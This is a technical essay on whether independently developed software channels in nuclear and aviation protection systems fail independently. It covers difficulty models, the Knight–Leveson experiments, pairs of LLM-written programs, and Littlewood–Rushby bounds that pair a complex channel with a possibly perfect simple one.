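When common-cause failure prevents one system from reaching the required reliability, ONR's principles call for at least two independent safety measures. At Sizewell B, the requirement for the two protection systems together was a pfd of 10⁻⁷, typically made up of 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary. This is a multiplication, and its justification relied on the secondary system being simple and hardware-based. (Littlewood and Rushby later showed that one can validly multiply a channel's pfd by the probability that the other channel contains any fault at all.)

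Despite significant research, ONR regards it as an open question whether the same multiplication can be justified for two complex computer-based systems. Where the required pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and a failure could cause a large release of radioactive material, ONR expects the second system to be simple hardware. An operator can propose two computer-based systems as a special case, but must examine all the relevant science, review precedents and commission an independent assessment of possible common causes of failure.

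The guide also restricts how small claims can be combined into a large one. Without a fuller justification, an operator can claim a pfd of only about 0.3 for a computer-based system. If three control systems might each prevent an accident, multiplying their claims gives 0.027. This would make demands on the protection system look rare, and might persuade the operator to build that system to a lower standard. ONR therefore limits the combined claim to about 0.1. If an operator wants more credit, the inspector should consider treating each control system as a safety system, with the evidence that this requires.

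The 2014 principles, last revised in January 2020, are still in force, but ONR has drafted a replacement, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Its principle on common-cause failure omits the limit of 10⁻⁵ but keeps the reasoning behind it. It states that common-cause failure, "not … the number of redundant trains", limits reliability, and that claims of high reliability are credible only with measures such as diversity and segregation. ONR (2026), which explains the revision, describes a general move towards higher-level principles that do not prescribe methods, but does not mention the limit.

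Consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR intends to publish the final version by the end of the year. The limit of 10⁻⁴ for computer-based systems is in the separate 2023 guide, so replacing the old principles does not remove it. But the guide cites the paragraph containing the 10⁻⁵ figure as one of the grounds for that limit. The guide is due for review in December 2026.

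## Why separately built channels fail on the same demands

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting one another. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, trace the idea to the 1970s. The programs run side by side while a voter compares their outputs, or they serve as the two channels of a one-out-of-two system. Supporters expected teams working separately to make different mistakes, so that their programs would seldom fail together. Some proposed testing each program less, or buying programs by mail order from hobbyists, expecting the vote to make up for the lower quality.

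Teams that never speak to one another still work on the same problem. If students sit the same exam in separate rooms, most of them will lose marks on the same hard questions without copying.

### The difficulty of a demand

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) turned this intuition into a model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They define the difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), as the proportion of potential programmers whose program would fail on x. A demand can be difficult because the calculation is intricate or because the specification describes it badly. If the specification is wrong about a demand, every program that follows it will fail on that demand, so the difficulty is 1.

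A program by a randomly chosen developer fails on x with probability θ(x). Weighting each demand by its probability P(x) in the operational profile gives the expected pfd:

pfd of one channel = Σ P(x) · θ(x)

Now choose two developers independently. On any given demand, the failure of one program does not affect the chance that the other fails, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all demands,

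pfd of the pair = Σ P(x) · θ(x)²

This is the mean of the squared difficulty. Multiplying the two channel pfds gives the square of the mean difficulty instead, which is never larger. The gap between them is the variance of the difficulty:

pfd of the pair = (pfd of one channel)² + variance of θ

Suppose that 1% of demands have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of zero. Each channel then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, and the pair has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times worse than the product. The reason is that a failure of channel A reveals something about the demand. It must be one of the hard 1%, and on those channel B fails one time in ten instead of one in a thousand. (In the terms of the beta-factor model, β is 10%.)

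The pfd of the pair depends on how unevenly the difficulty is spread, even if the pfd of each channel stays the same.

| Share of demands that are hard | Difficulty of each | One channel | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities gives the right result only in the top row. Eckhardt and Lee proved that programs from the same population fail independently only if every demand has the same difficulty, apart from demands that never occur. Few engineers would believe that all demands on a real protection system are equally difficult, since some involve one slowly drifting reading and others involve several sensors disagreeing within a second. The bottom row shows the effect of a mistake in a shared specification, where the second channel adds no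 protection.

Eckhardt and Lee focused mainly on majority voting. By the two-out-of-three formula, a vote among three programs fails with probability 0.028 on the demands with a difficulty of 0.1, so the system's pfd is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, still lower than that of one program. But if 60% of developers would get a demand wrong, a vote among three gets it wrong about 65% of the time, and adding more voters pushes this towards 100%. Adding versions therefore cannot bring the expected pfd much below the frequency of demands that most developers would get wrong.

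### Channels built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two channels come from different development methods, such as different programming languages or algorithms. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and

pfd of the pair = Σ P(x) · θA(x) · θB(x) = pfdA × pfdB + covariance of θA and θB

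The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if those demands tend to be easy for the other, and both channels then fail on the same demand less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all demands are slow and half are fast. A channel developed with method A fails with probability 1.9 × 10⁻³ on slow demands and 10⁻⁴ on fast ones, and for method B the figures are reversed. Each channel then has a pfd of 10⁻³. On either kind of demand, both channels fail with probability 1.9 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, so the pair has a pfd of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, about a fifth of the 10⁻⁶ given by multiplying the two channels' pfds.

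Opposite weaknesses do not guarantee such a result. Suppose 98% of demands have a difficulty of zero for both methods. Another 1% have a difficulty of 0.09 for method A and 0.01 for method B, and the last 1% have the reverse. Each channel again has a pfd of 10⁻³, but the pair has a pfd of 0.02 × 0.09 × 0.01 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is 18 times the product. The pair does worse than the product because both channels fail only within the same 2% of demands, even though the methods differ sharply on those demands. Real software is probably more like this example, since most demands are routine whichever language the programmers use.

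Mixing methods still helps in a weaker sense. Because (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, θA × θB is never more than the average of θA² and θB². So if half of the single-method pairs use A and half use B, the channels in a mixed pair fail together no more often, on average, than those in single-method pairs. But if one method is much better than the other, a mixed pair may fail together more often than two channels built by the better method.

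Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) point out in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* that if difficulty is the same for every demand in one channel, the covariance is zero and the channels fail independently, however much difficulty varies in the other. A hardware channel might come close to this if every demand needs the same set of relays and valves.

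The hardware's difficulty usually varies too, but engineers can estimate it. The reactor that prompted Bishop and colleagues' paper had fewer than 20 types of demand, each with an estimated hardware pfd. For the software in the other channel, only the overall pfd was available. They therefore assume that as many of the software's failures as possible fall on the demands where the hardware is weakest. Suppose the hardware channel has a pfd of 10⁻² on 5% of demands and 10⁻⁴ on the rest, about 6 × 10⁻⁴ on average, and the software has a pfd of 10⁻³. Multiplying the averages gives a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁷ that hardware and software fail together. In the worst case, all the software failures fall on the 5%, giving 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. This bound does not assume independence across demand types, but it does assume that all demands of one type are equally hard.

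### The average pair and the actual pair

The pfds in these models are averages over all the programs that developers might have written. A plant runs two particular programs, each of which either always fails on a given demand or never does. Their joint pfd is the probability that a demand is one on which both fail, and it can be far from the average.

In the example with 1% of hard demands, suppose only one mistake is possible, one in ten developers makes it, and it causes failure on all the hard demands. Then in 1% of pairs both programs contain the mistake, and the pair has a pfd of 10⁻². The other 99% of pairs never fail together. The average is still 10⁻⁴, but no pair has that pfd. If the hard demands instead involve thousands of unrelated details, and each developer gets a different tenth of them wrong, the difficulty function is the same, but almost every pair has a pfd close to 10⁻⁴.

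Eckhardt and Lee draw a comparison with hardware, where engineers want the reliability of a particular device but have data on devices of its type. Such data are less reassuring for software, because two programs for the same job can differ much more than two relays from the same production line. For this reason, *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) examines the reliability of a specific pair of programs. The models show that an assessor is not justified in assuming that the programs fail independently, but they do not provide a probability of joint failure to use instead.

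### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

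The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure counts would predict about 127 tests with more than one failure. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

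Their counts also show how much a second program helps. A single program failed on about 700 of the million tests on average. Both programs in a pair failed on about 13, averaged over all 351 possible pairs, whereas independent failures would give 0.36. The average pair therefore failed about 36 times as often as independence predicts, but about 54 times less often than a single program.

Individual pairs were very different from this average.

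| Programs | Failures of each | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 7 and 22 | 71 and 9,656 | 0.7 | 0 |

Using programs 8 and 20 together would have had no advantage over using program 8 alone, even though students at different universities wrote them.

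About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they sometimes give different answers because the program has limited precision. Other students, when checking whether three points lie on a line, handled an angle of 180 degrees or an angle of zero, but not both. One program with this gap failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

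Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson report that many joint failures came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. The same kind of input triggered these faults, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

### Criticism and a second experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the results measured only "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". He and his former students also argued that the problem was too small, that the programs were tested too little, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six teams had written flight-control programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults the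 teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that the number of identical faults is a poor measure of how often programs fail together, and that UCLA had not published failure rates for the six programs or tested whether the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's own programs had been more reliable than those in earlier UCLA experiments that did report failure rates. They noted that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

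The reply is convincing on the statistics. The critics' complaint about scale is stronger, although it also applies to UCLA's programs, since none of them was longer than a few thousand lines. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they studied. A better process could reduce the number of shared faults, but someone would have to show that it makes the remaining failures independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), who analysed the faults in the 27 programs, thought that minor changes to the development environment would have little effect on those faults.

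NASA sponsored a larger experiment, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program. John Kelly, one of the critics, helped run it. On 921,000 inputs, the average program failed with probability 0.006 and the average system of three versions with probability 0.0002, about 30 times lower. The failures were again not independent. If the three versions had voted by majority and failed independently at the average rate, the system's failure probability would have been about 0.0001. The observed figure was about twice that, a much smaller gap than in Knight and Leveson's experiment. This suggests that the penalty for dependence varies greatly between projects.

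### Thousands of programs from a contest website

Both experiments used a few dozen programs at most. In his doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) used programs from the Online Judge, a website where people worldwide submit solutions to programming problems. In a related paper, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) analysed 36,123 programs for one problem and then 89,402 programs for 60 problems.

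With reliable programs, using a pair instead of one reduced the probability of failure by a factor of about 100 on average. If each channel had a pfd of 10⁻⁴, that reduction would give the pair a pfd of 10⁻⁶, whereas independent failures would give 10⁻⁸. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Writing the two programs in different languages (C, C++ or Pascal) helped only a little.

Differences in difficulty between demands can explain the change from near-independence to strong dependence. Poor programs fail on all sorts of demands. Debugging first removes the mistakes that cause failures on many demands, so the remaining failures occur on the few demands that many people get wrong. A developer therefore cannot measure dependence between early, buggy versions and assume that it will be no worse in the finished product.

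### Programs written by language models

A practical objection to N-version programming was always that a second program costs about as much as the first. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, asked 14 language models to write programs for three Online Judge problems in C, C++, Java and Pascal. They requested 24,800 programs for each problem and compared them with human submissions from before such models were in use. After discarding programs that failed every test, they formed one-out-of-two pairs and measured the gain from pairing as the average pfd of a single program divided by the average pfd of a pair. They repeated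 the calculation while removing the worst programs step by step, to see how the gain changed as the pool became more reliable.

On the 3n+1 problem, at an average pfd of 10⁻⁷, pairing programs improved reliability about 11,500-fold for the model-written programs and 1,900-fold for the human-written ones. If the paired programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been 10⁷-fold. Both kinds fell far short of that, as earlier human-written programs had. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models learned similar habits from overlapping training data.

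In another problem, Factors and Factorials, human-written pairs had a larger gain than model-written pairs at an average pfd of 10⁻⁵ (2,093-fold versus 1,206-fold).

These large ratios seem to reflect mostly the number of perfect programs in each pool, and to be little evidence of whether the imperfect ones make different mistakes. With 5,000 tests, a program that fails once has a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so a pool can average 10⁻⁷ only if nearly all its programs are perfect. Suppose a pool of n programs contains one imperfect program, with pfd q. The average single program has a pfd of q/n. If the calculation allows a program to be paired with itself, the average pair has a pfd of q/n², and the improvement is n, whatever the fault is. The human pool for Factors and Factorials contained 2,091 perfect programs and the model-written pool 1,205, which almost exactly match the two ratios. For 3n+1 there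 were 11,503 perfect model-written programs, close to the 11,500-fold gain. Almeida and colleagues urge caution at this end of the scale, because a single remaining type of fault can dominate a depleted pool and inflate the gain.

The results at higher pfds are based on more failures. For 3n+1 at an average pfd of 10⁻⁴, the gain was 168-fold for human pairs and about 3,340-fold for model-written pairs, compared with 10,000-fold under independence. Pairs of one human and one model-written program gained about 6,340-fold. In some pools for this problem, these mixed pairs did better than they would under independence, as Littlewood and Miller's formula predicts when the covariance is negative.

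The individual test cases suggest why mixing helps. In 3n+1, a program receives two numbers, i and j. Of the 5,000 test cases, 3,725 were hard for people, with failure rates of about 43%, while the programs from commercial models failed on only about 2.5%. Given the ranges that Almeida and colleagues used, there are exactly 3,725 cases in which i is larger than j. Apparently many people assumed that the smaller number would come first. (These figures also show why poor programs look almost independent. If the other cases had given no trouble, one human program would have a pfd of 0.32 and a pair 0.14, not far from the product, 0.10.)

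Mixed pairs did not always come close to independence. In the third problem, Factovisors, at an average pfd of 10⁻⁵, mixed pairs improved reliability 407-fold, compared with 212-fold for human pairs and 119-fold for model-written ones. Independence would have given a 100,000-fold improvement. Almeida and colleagues call the most striking mixed result, a gain of over 2.9 million-fold in 3n+1 with the smaller, freely downloadable models, deceptive because almost all of the reliability came from the human program. When only a few imperfect programs remain on each side, whether any of them fail on the same test is also partly luck.

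The three problems are short contest exercises, and solutions to similar ones have long been available online, so they may have been in the models' training data. The tests also weighted every input equally, whereas some demands on a protection system are more likely than others. The study supports using a model-written program alongside a human-written one so that the two contain different mistakes, but it does not provide a factor that could be applied to reactor software.

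### Why tests cannot confirm independence

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming two channels are independent at the levels of reliability where that assumption matters most. Their argument applies even to channels whose teams used different sensors, algorithms and languages.

If two channels each have a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and the pair is claimed to have a pfd of 10⁻⁸, testing the pair directly would take about 4.6 × 10⁸ demands without a joint failure to support that claim with 99% confidence. At one minute per demand, one simulator would need about 875 years.

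Suppose they test for independence instead. They now have to show that B still fails only one time in 10,000 when A has failed. That takes about 46,000 failures of A, all of which B handles correctly. Since A fails once in 10,000 demands, they have to run

46,000 × 10,000 = 4.6 × 10⁸ demands

The number of demands is the same, and after that many the testers could claim 10⁻⁸ for the pair without relying on independence. They could save time by testing only the demands on which A fails, but if the testers knew which those were, the programmers would repair A.

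Testing each channel separately takes far fewer demands, about 46,000 for 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴. However, if neither channel fails, the tests give no information about whether their failures would coincide. Butler and Finelli also found the arguments for independence that do not rely on testing too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. Using different languages and separate offices is a reason to expect fewer shared mistakes, but it does not show that the covariance is zero, or even below 10⁻⁸.

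Dependence is much easier to detect. If two channels with pfds of 10⁻³ fail independently, the chance of at least one joint failure in 10,000 demands is about 1%, so a single joint failure in that many demands is good evidence against independence. Testing the pair as a whole can also support a modest claim, such as a pfd of 10⁻⁴, without assuming independence.

### Whether a second channel is worth having

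Diversity is still useful. Knight and Leveson's average pair was about 54 times more reliable than a single program, and van der Meulen found an average gain of about a hundredfold. Such gains may cost less than making one program a hundred times more reliable, since the last faults in a program are the slowest to find. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) judged that diversity could achieve more than trying to write one highly reliable program. Littlewood and Rushby note that the diverse flight-control systems of Airbus aircraft have been used extensively, apparently without a critical failure in the diverse parts.

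Knight and Leveson questioned whether the money spent on N-version programming would achieve more elsewhere. In 1990 they pointed out that almost nobody had compared the technique with alternatives such as better testing or formal proof. Language models change the comparison by making each version cheap to write, but somebody still has to validate and maintain every version that goes into service.

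The case for diversity is strongest when the channels differ in more than their code. Two teams working from the same specification share its mistakes, and programs that read the same sensor all receive its errors. In the nuclear industry, designers often have one channel monitor temperature, for instance, and another monitor pressure or flow. A fault that is hard to recognize from temperature readings may cause an obvious drop in pressure, so designers have a physical reason to expect the channels to fail on different demands.

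## Pairing a complex channel with one that may be free of faults

Sizewell B's two protection systems differ in complexity as well as technology. Besides deciding when to trip the reactor, the Primary Protection System tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts, which helps to explain its 100,000 lines of software. The hard-wired Secondary Protection System does much less. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) reports that both systems have four redundant sets of equipment and act when two of the four request action. This redundancy does not protect against a design fault that all four sets share.

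The size of the program caused concern before the station opened. The Independent reported that the British Computer Society's task force, in an open letter, called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in such a long program and proposed upgrading the secondary system. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament that nuclear inspectors would not let the software operate until the plant's owner had made an acceptable safety case.

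The difficulty of assessing this plant led Littlewood and Rushby to a new way of combining two channels. The secondary system, unlike the primary, is simple enough that someone might claim, with high but not complete confidence, that it is free of faults. They therefore use a pfd for the complex channel, A, and a probability of imperfection for the simple channel, B. The probability of imperfection is the probability that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. A channel without such a fault is "perfect" in their sense, even if it has harmless defects such as a misspelt message on a display.

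### The proof

Let pA be the pfd of channel A and pB the probability that channel B is imperfect, and suppose for now that we know both. On any demand, there are four possibilities.

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | The pair succeeds | The pair succeeds |
| A fails | The pair succeeds | The pair may fail |

The pair can fail only in the last case. An imperfect B would probably still handle most demands, but nobody knows which ones, so Littlewood and Rushby assume that B fails whenever A does. The pair's pfd is then at most the probability that A fails on the demand and B is imperfect.

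These two events are independent. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its developers finished it, and it stays the same on every demand. Learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that the next demand will defeat A. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

pfd of the pair ≤ pA × pB

If A fails on one demand in a thousand and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair has a pfd of at most 10⁻⁵.

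The same step is not valid if we only know B's pfd. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on the demand, but whether it fails does, so we would also need to know the covariance of difficulty.

The disadvantage is that pB is usually much larger than B's pfd. Suppose one in a hundred versions of B would contain a fault, and a faulty version would fail on one demand in a thousand. The average pfd of B is then 10⁻⁵, and multiplying it by A's pfd of 10⁻³ would give 10⁻⁸, a thousand times lower than the bound. But if a faulty B failed on exactly the demands on which A also fails, the average pfd of the pair would be 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵, which equals the bound.

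As with the difficulty models, the result is an average over the programs that developers might have written. In the worst case, 99 pairs in 100 never fail and the hundredth fails as often as A alone. Over a long period, such as 10,000 demands, a system with an ordinary pfd of 10⁻⁵ would have a 9.5% chance of at least one failure. For this pair the chance is at most 1%, because the pair can fail only if B is imperfect.

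The theorem also assumes that both channels are meant to handle the demand. According to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1989), Sizewell B's primary system would protect against all faults in the plant, and the secondary system only against "the less unlikely faults". For the rarest kinds of demand, then, the reactor depends on the primary system alone. If these made up 1% of demands (an invented figure), they would add 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ to the combined pfd, however good the secondary system was.

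### When doubts about the channels are linked

In practice, assessors know neither pA nor pB, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, they may wonder whether the plant's engineers explained the requirements properly, and begin to doubt B too.

Suppose the assessors think there is a 90% chance that the engineers explained the requirements well, in which case pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. Otherwise pA is 10⁻² and pB is 10⁻¹. On average, pA is about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and pB about 1.1 × 10⁻², and these averages multiply to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the bound on the pair's pfd is 10⁻⁷ in the good case and 10⁻³ in the bad one, which averages about 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the averages therefore understates the average bound by a factor of more than eight.

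Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to set aside a probability C for flaws common to both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. They assume the worst about such a flaw, namely that A fails on every demand and B is imperfect. If P(A) and P(B) are the assessors' average values for pA and pB, then

chance that the pair fails on the next demand ≤ C + P(A) × P(B)

They consider values such as 10⁻⁷ plausible for genuine common causes, because the two channels share little except their top-level safety requirements. But C must also account for any other link between the assessors' beliefs, so they suggest 10⁻⁵, based on the claim limits of British regulators. The table shows the results for different values of C.

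| C | P(A) | P(B) | Bound for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first row is Littlewood and Rushby's own example. Making B ten times less likely to be imperfect almost halves the bound. After that, C makes up nearly all of the bound, so further work on either channel barely reduces it.

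A C of 10⁻⁵ may be too small. Littlewood and Rushby argue that C only has to cover common causes. They say that assessors who find A more likely to fail on certain demands have no reason to doubt B, because a mechanically checked proof covers all demands alike. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) are less sure, because a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is difficult, which could reasonably lower an assessor's confidence in B. This seems right, since somebody had to understand the problem well enough to write the specification for the proof. The assessors in the example above would need a C of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻⁵.

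For a claim of 10⁻⁹, such as the one for the UK EPR's safety systems, C has to be below 10⁻⁹ even if B is certain to be perfect. The assessors would have to be more than 99.9999999% sure that the two channels share no fatal flaw. With C at 10⁻⁵, the bound is at least ten thousand times too high. That C is also too high for Sizewell B's requirement of 10⁻⁷ for both systems together. Even if we read the secondary system's 10⁻⁴ as a probability of imperfection, the formula gives 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times the requirement.

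C may be too pessimistic, because many flaws that defeated A on every demand would show up in the first test. But testing would not reveal a mistaken requirement that is also built into the test oracle. Even without such mistakes, assessors with a C of 10⁻⁵ could claim 10⁻⁹ only if they could show that a shared flaw would defeat the pair on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby leave open whether people should be sceptical of claims of ultra-high reliability or whether the formula is too crude for such claims because C combines real common causes with linked beliefs.

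### Bounds that need fewer beliefs

Assessors can avoid estimating C by stating separate beliefs about each channel and assuming the worst about how those beliefs are linked. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, derive the rule that assessors can multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻² can be at least 90% confident that the pair has a pfd below 10⁻⁷. The product can exceed 10⁻⁷ only if at least one of the two claims is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 5%.

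The rule does not limit how unreliable the pair might be in the remaining 10% of cases. If both claims are wrong together, A could fail on every demand and B could be certain to be imperfect. In the worst case, the chance of failure on the next demand is therefore about 0.05, despite the claim of 10⁻⁷.

Assessors can do much better if they can rule out the extremes. Suppose they are certain that pA is no worse than 10⁻³ and pB no worse than 10⁻¹. The worst case then has a 5% chance of a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and the bound falls to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶. (Littlewood and Povyakalo print 10⁻⁵, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

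Some assessors multiply pessimistic figures, hoping that the pessimism makes up for any link between their beliefs. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that it is enough to raise each average by one standard deviation of the assessor's belief about that number. For the assessors who worried about badly explained requirements, this gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is safely above the 10⁻⁴ that their beliefs imply.

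Another of the paper's bounds, 2 × 10⁻⁶, does not hold. It is meant for assessors who hold the 95% beliefs above and whose average values for pA and pB are at most 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². These assessors could consistently believe there is a nine-in-a-million chance of a shared flaw that makes A fail on every demand and B imperfect, which alone adds 9 × 10⁻⁶. A safe figure is 10⁻⁵, because the pair cannot fail on more demands than A does.

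Zhao and colleagues address a different weakness, which concerns testing. A long run of tests without failures might mean that B is perfect, but also that it has a fault with a tiny pfd. In the worst case, the tests therefore add little to the probability of perfection. Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement and call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is no higher than some small number ε. If pB is now the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect,

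pfd of the pair ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term omits pA because a quasi-perfect B might fail only on demands where A also fails. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and the same two 95% beliefs, now about pA and the new pB, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the pair has a pfd below 1.99 × 10⁻⁷, about twice the earlier figure.

In return, testing can support a stronger claim about the pair. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an example loosely based on Knight and Leveson's 27 student programs. They assume 95% confidence that A has a pfd below 10⁻⁴. After ten million demands on B without failure, the assessor can be 85% confident that the pair's pfd is below about 10⁻⁶, using ε = 10⁻⁶. If B has to be strictly perfect, the same evidence supports only a weaker bound of 7.6 × 10⁻⁵. After 100,000 demands, however, the two approaches give almost the same result, and few projects could run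 ten million.

The bound for the pair also depends on the choice of ε. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its life, Zhao and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁴, which gives B a 99% chance of never failing. That may be good enough for B as a single system, but the formula then gives a bound of about 10⁻⁴ or more for the pair. To claim 10⁻⁶ for the pair, an assessor needs a much smaller ε, and so much more evidence about B.

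None of these results applies when both channels are complex and almost certain to contain faults. For such pairs, *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) starts from the assessor's probability that the dependence between the channels is "not worse than independence". The experiments with diverse programs suggest that this probability would be hard to justify.

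### Guards that intervene wrongly

A second channel can also do harm by tripping a healthy reactor. It can do so at any time, whereas a missed trip matters only when a demand arrives.

The same problem affects a guard, a component that checks another component during operation and can override it. Littlewood and Rushby call it a monitor and consider its use in aircraft. A complex operational channel performs the required function, and a simple guard raises an alarm if the channel violates a safety property. Other systems then ignore the channel, and a backup or the pilots take over. Aviation guidance suggests that a Level C channel with a Level A guard can satisfy Level A.

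Because the operational channel runs continuously, its failure rate takes the place of a pfd:

missed failures per hour ≤ M₁ + F₁ × P₁

wrongful interventions per hour ≤ M₂ + F₂ × P₂

F₁ is the failure rate of the operational channel, and P₁ is the probability that the guard has a fault that could make it miss such a failure. P₂ is the probability that the guard has a fault that could make it intervene wrongly, and F₂ is the rate at which a guard with such a fault would intervene wrongly. M₁ and M₂ cover parts that the guard and the channel share, such as sensors.

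Suppose the operational channel fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and the other three figures are all 10⁻³, and ignore the shared parts. The guard reduces the rate of unhandled failures from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, but it introduces wrongful interventions at 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred for every missed failure. If the backup always works when the guard intervenes correctly, the guard reduces the total risk unless a wrongful intervention is at least about ten times as harmful as a missed failure.

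The harm depends on the situation. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A guard had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset one of the aircraft's data buses, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

Preventing false alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could no longer send commands to the pumps. Another component monitored the fuel levels independently, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false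 alarms. They would prefer a guard that checks how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. It could warn the pilots much earlier, and a false alarm would only make them go through a checklist.

### Faults in the requirements

The guard on Flight 903 worked as specified, so a valid proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the displays from going blank.

Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by defining perfection as the absence of dangerous failures, whatever the written requirements say. A program correctly proved to meet its specification is still imperfect if a mistake in the specification could cause a dangerous failure. Doubt about a mistake in B's specification alone is included in P(B), and doubt about one shared by both channels is included in C. The mathematics remains sound, but assessors must still estimate how likely such mistakes are without help from the proof.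 The 737 MAX and the record of other aircraft accidents suggest that assessors should allow for more doubt about the requirements than about coding errors.

Designers can reduce the risk by basing B's specification on the top-level safety claims instead of the detailed software requirements. A plant engineer can check a claim such as "the reactor trips before the pressure reaches this limit" more easily than several hundred pages about how the software should achieve it.

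Some imperfections fit the theorem less well. A guard can observe a physical event only through signs of it, such as an implausible sensor reading, and a sign may be reliable in some conditions and misleading in others. Littlewood and Rushby concede that this requires a measure of reliability rather than a probability of perfection. But a failure probability that varies with the demand may be correlated with the failures of channel A, which is the difficulty the theorem avoided. If an unusual event misleads the sensors of both channels, a perfect program in channel B may not help.

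### What the probability means and where it comes from

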